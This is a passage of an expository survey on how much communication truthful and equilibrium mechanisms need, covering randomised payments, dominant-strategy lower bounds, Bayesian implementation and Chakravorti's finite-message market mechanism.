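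Randomised payments avoid most of the extra communication that truthfulness requires if agents care only about their average payoff. Suppose an agent's type is a single number r, its value per unit. The truthful payment depends on how much the agent would have received at every lower report, which can take long to calculate. Instead, the planner can pick one lower report z at random, run the procedure once more to find how much the agent would have received at z, and charge r times the difference between the actual quantity and the quantity at z. This payment is right on average. Dobzinski and Ron prove that truthfulness also requires only modest extra communication for every convex set of types if payments may be random.

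The average number of bits can behave differently from the maximum. Suppose two agents want an object and their values are equally likely to be any γ-bit number. Honest agents can announce their values one binary digit at a time and stop at the first difference, which takes at most four bits on average, however large γ is. Fadel and Segal show that any mechanism with an efficient ex post equilibrium must sometimes reveal a value almost exactly to set the price. It therefore needs at least (γ − 2)/64 bits on average, which grows without limit as γ increases.

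### Rounds do not rescue dominant strategies

If the planner requires dominant strategies, extra rounds save very little. Dobzinski and colleagues study two agents who share m identical units and have declining marginal values, the whole-unit version of concave utility. In an ex post equilibrium, a binary search finds the point where the two lists of marginal values cross, and the agents then report the values needed for VCG. This takes a number of bits polynomial in log m. A dominant-strategy mechanism takes a number at least proportional to m·log m, about as many as a full report. For a million units, log₂ m is about 20, while m·log₂ m is about 20 million.

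The proof uses the same kind of strange plan as the auction with successive bids. Suppose Alice sends the same first message for two value functions that imply different payments for Bob, and Bob can send either of two first messages and end up with the same number of units. Alice could then plan to act according to one function after Bob's first message and according to the other after his second. Bob would want to send whichever message led to the lower payment, which would depend on Alice's plan, so he would have no dominant strategy. To prevent this, Alice's first message must determine what Bob will pay for each quantity he might get. It must therefore reveal almost her entire function, so using more rounds doesn't reduce the amount of communication.

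When the units are identical, a mechanism can still approximate the maximum value. Dobzinski and colleagues construct a dominant-strategy mechanism that achieves at least a 1 − ε fraction of it, using a number of questions polynomial in n, log m and 1/ε.

Much less can be saved when the items differ, even if they are gross substitutes, for which a list of prices is enough to verify efficiency. Dobzinski and colleagues show that exact efficiency in dominant strategies then takes exponentially many bits. They left open whether a mechanism with short messages could come close. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) proves that with many bidders and a polynomial number of bits, the share of the maximum value that a deterministic mechanism can guarantee falls towards zero as the number of items, m, grows. The theorem assumes that nobody loses by taking part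 and that the mechanism never pays bidders. Qiu's upper bound on this share falls slowly, at a rate of about (log m/m)^(1/7), so m/log m must grow 128-fold for the bound to halve.

Randomisation helps when there are only two bidders. Qiu's mechanism gives away some of the items at random. For each remaining item, the bidder who reports the higher marginal value may buy it at the other's reported value. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, and if each bidder's marginal values decline, the mechanism achieves at least 61.8 percent of the maximum on average. But for a class of gross-substitutes valuations, even a randomised dominant-strategy mechanism needs exponentially many bits to guarantee 99.99 percent of the maximum.

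### Relying on shared knowledge

Agents who don't know one another's types may still agree on the probabilities of those types. If they do, and the types are independent, the planner can aim for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Fadel and Segal prove that reaching an efficient outcome then takes no more bits with selfish agents than with honest ones. The planner needs only payments with the right average, not the exact ex post payments, and can calculate these averages from the messages that honest agents would send anyway.

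Other goals can still require a lot of communication, because the planner may have to keep agents from learning too much. In Fadel and Segal's example, a manager wants one of k consequences, and only an expert knows which of k actions leads to which consequence. If both are honest, the manager names the consequence and the expert names the action, which takes 20 bits for 1,024 actions. But a selfish expert who knew the request would name their own preferred action. The expert therefore has to reveal much of what each action does before learning what the manager wants, which takes more than 400 bits.

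Mechanisms can save far more when agents know one another's types. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, study auctions in which agents can bid on packages of items. An efficient equilibrium needs a number of bids that grows only with the square of the number of agents if they know one another's valuations, but it may need a bid on every package if valuations are private.

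Chakravorti considers markets in which only some agents know the true state of the world, including everything relevant to the others' utilities, and the rest know part of it. For instance, several sellers may know the quality of the used cars on offer while buyers do not. The goal is a *rational expectations equilibrium*, in which prices both clear the market and reveal the sellers' information to the buyers. Chakravorti proves that if more than two agents are fully informed, a mechanism with finite messages can fully implement these equilibria.

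Each agent announces a bundle of goods, a list of prices and one more number, so with L goods a message contains 2L + 1 numbers. Only the prices from three of the informed agents count. If at least two of them name the same prices, the mechanism posts those prices, and uninformed agents can infer the state from them. A single informed agent who lies about the prices therefore cannot change them. An agent who wants a different bundle can get it by sending the highest number, if the bundle is affordable at the prices the others support. So in equilibrium, each agent must already have their best affordable bundle.

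The message length doesn't depend on how complicated the utility functions are or how many states are possible. But the mechanism uses a refinement of Bayesian equilibrium rather than dominant strategies, and this refinement requires that agents still want to send the same messages after seeing the posted prices. The planner must also find three people who know everything relevant about the economy. Chakravorti left open whether finite messages could work in a wide class of economies with no fully informed agents.
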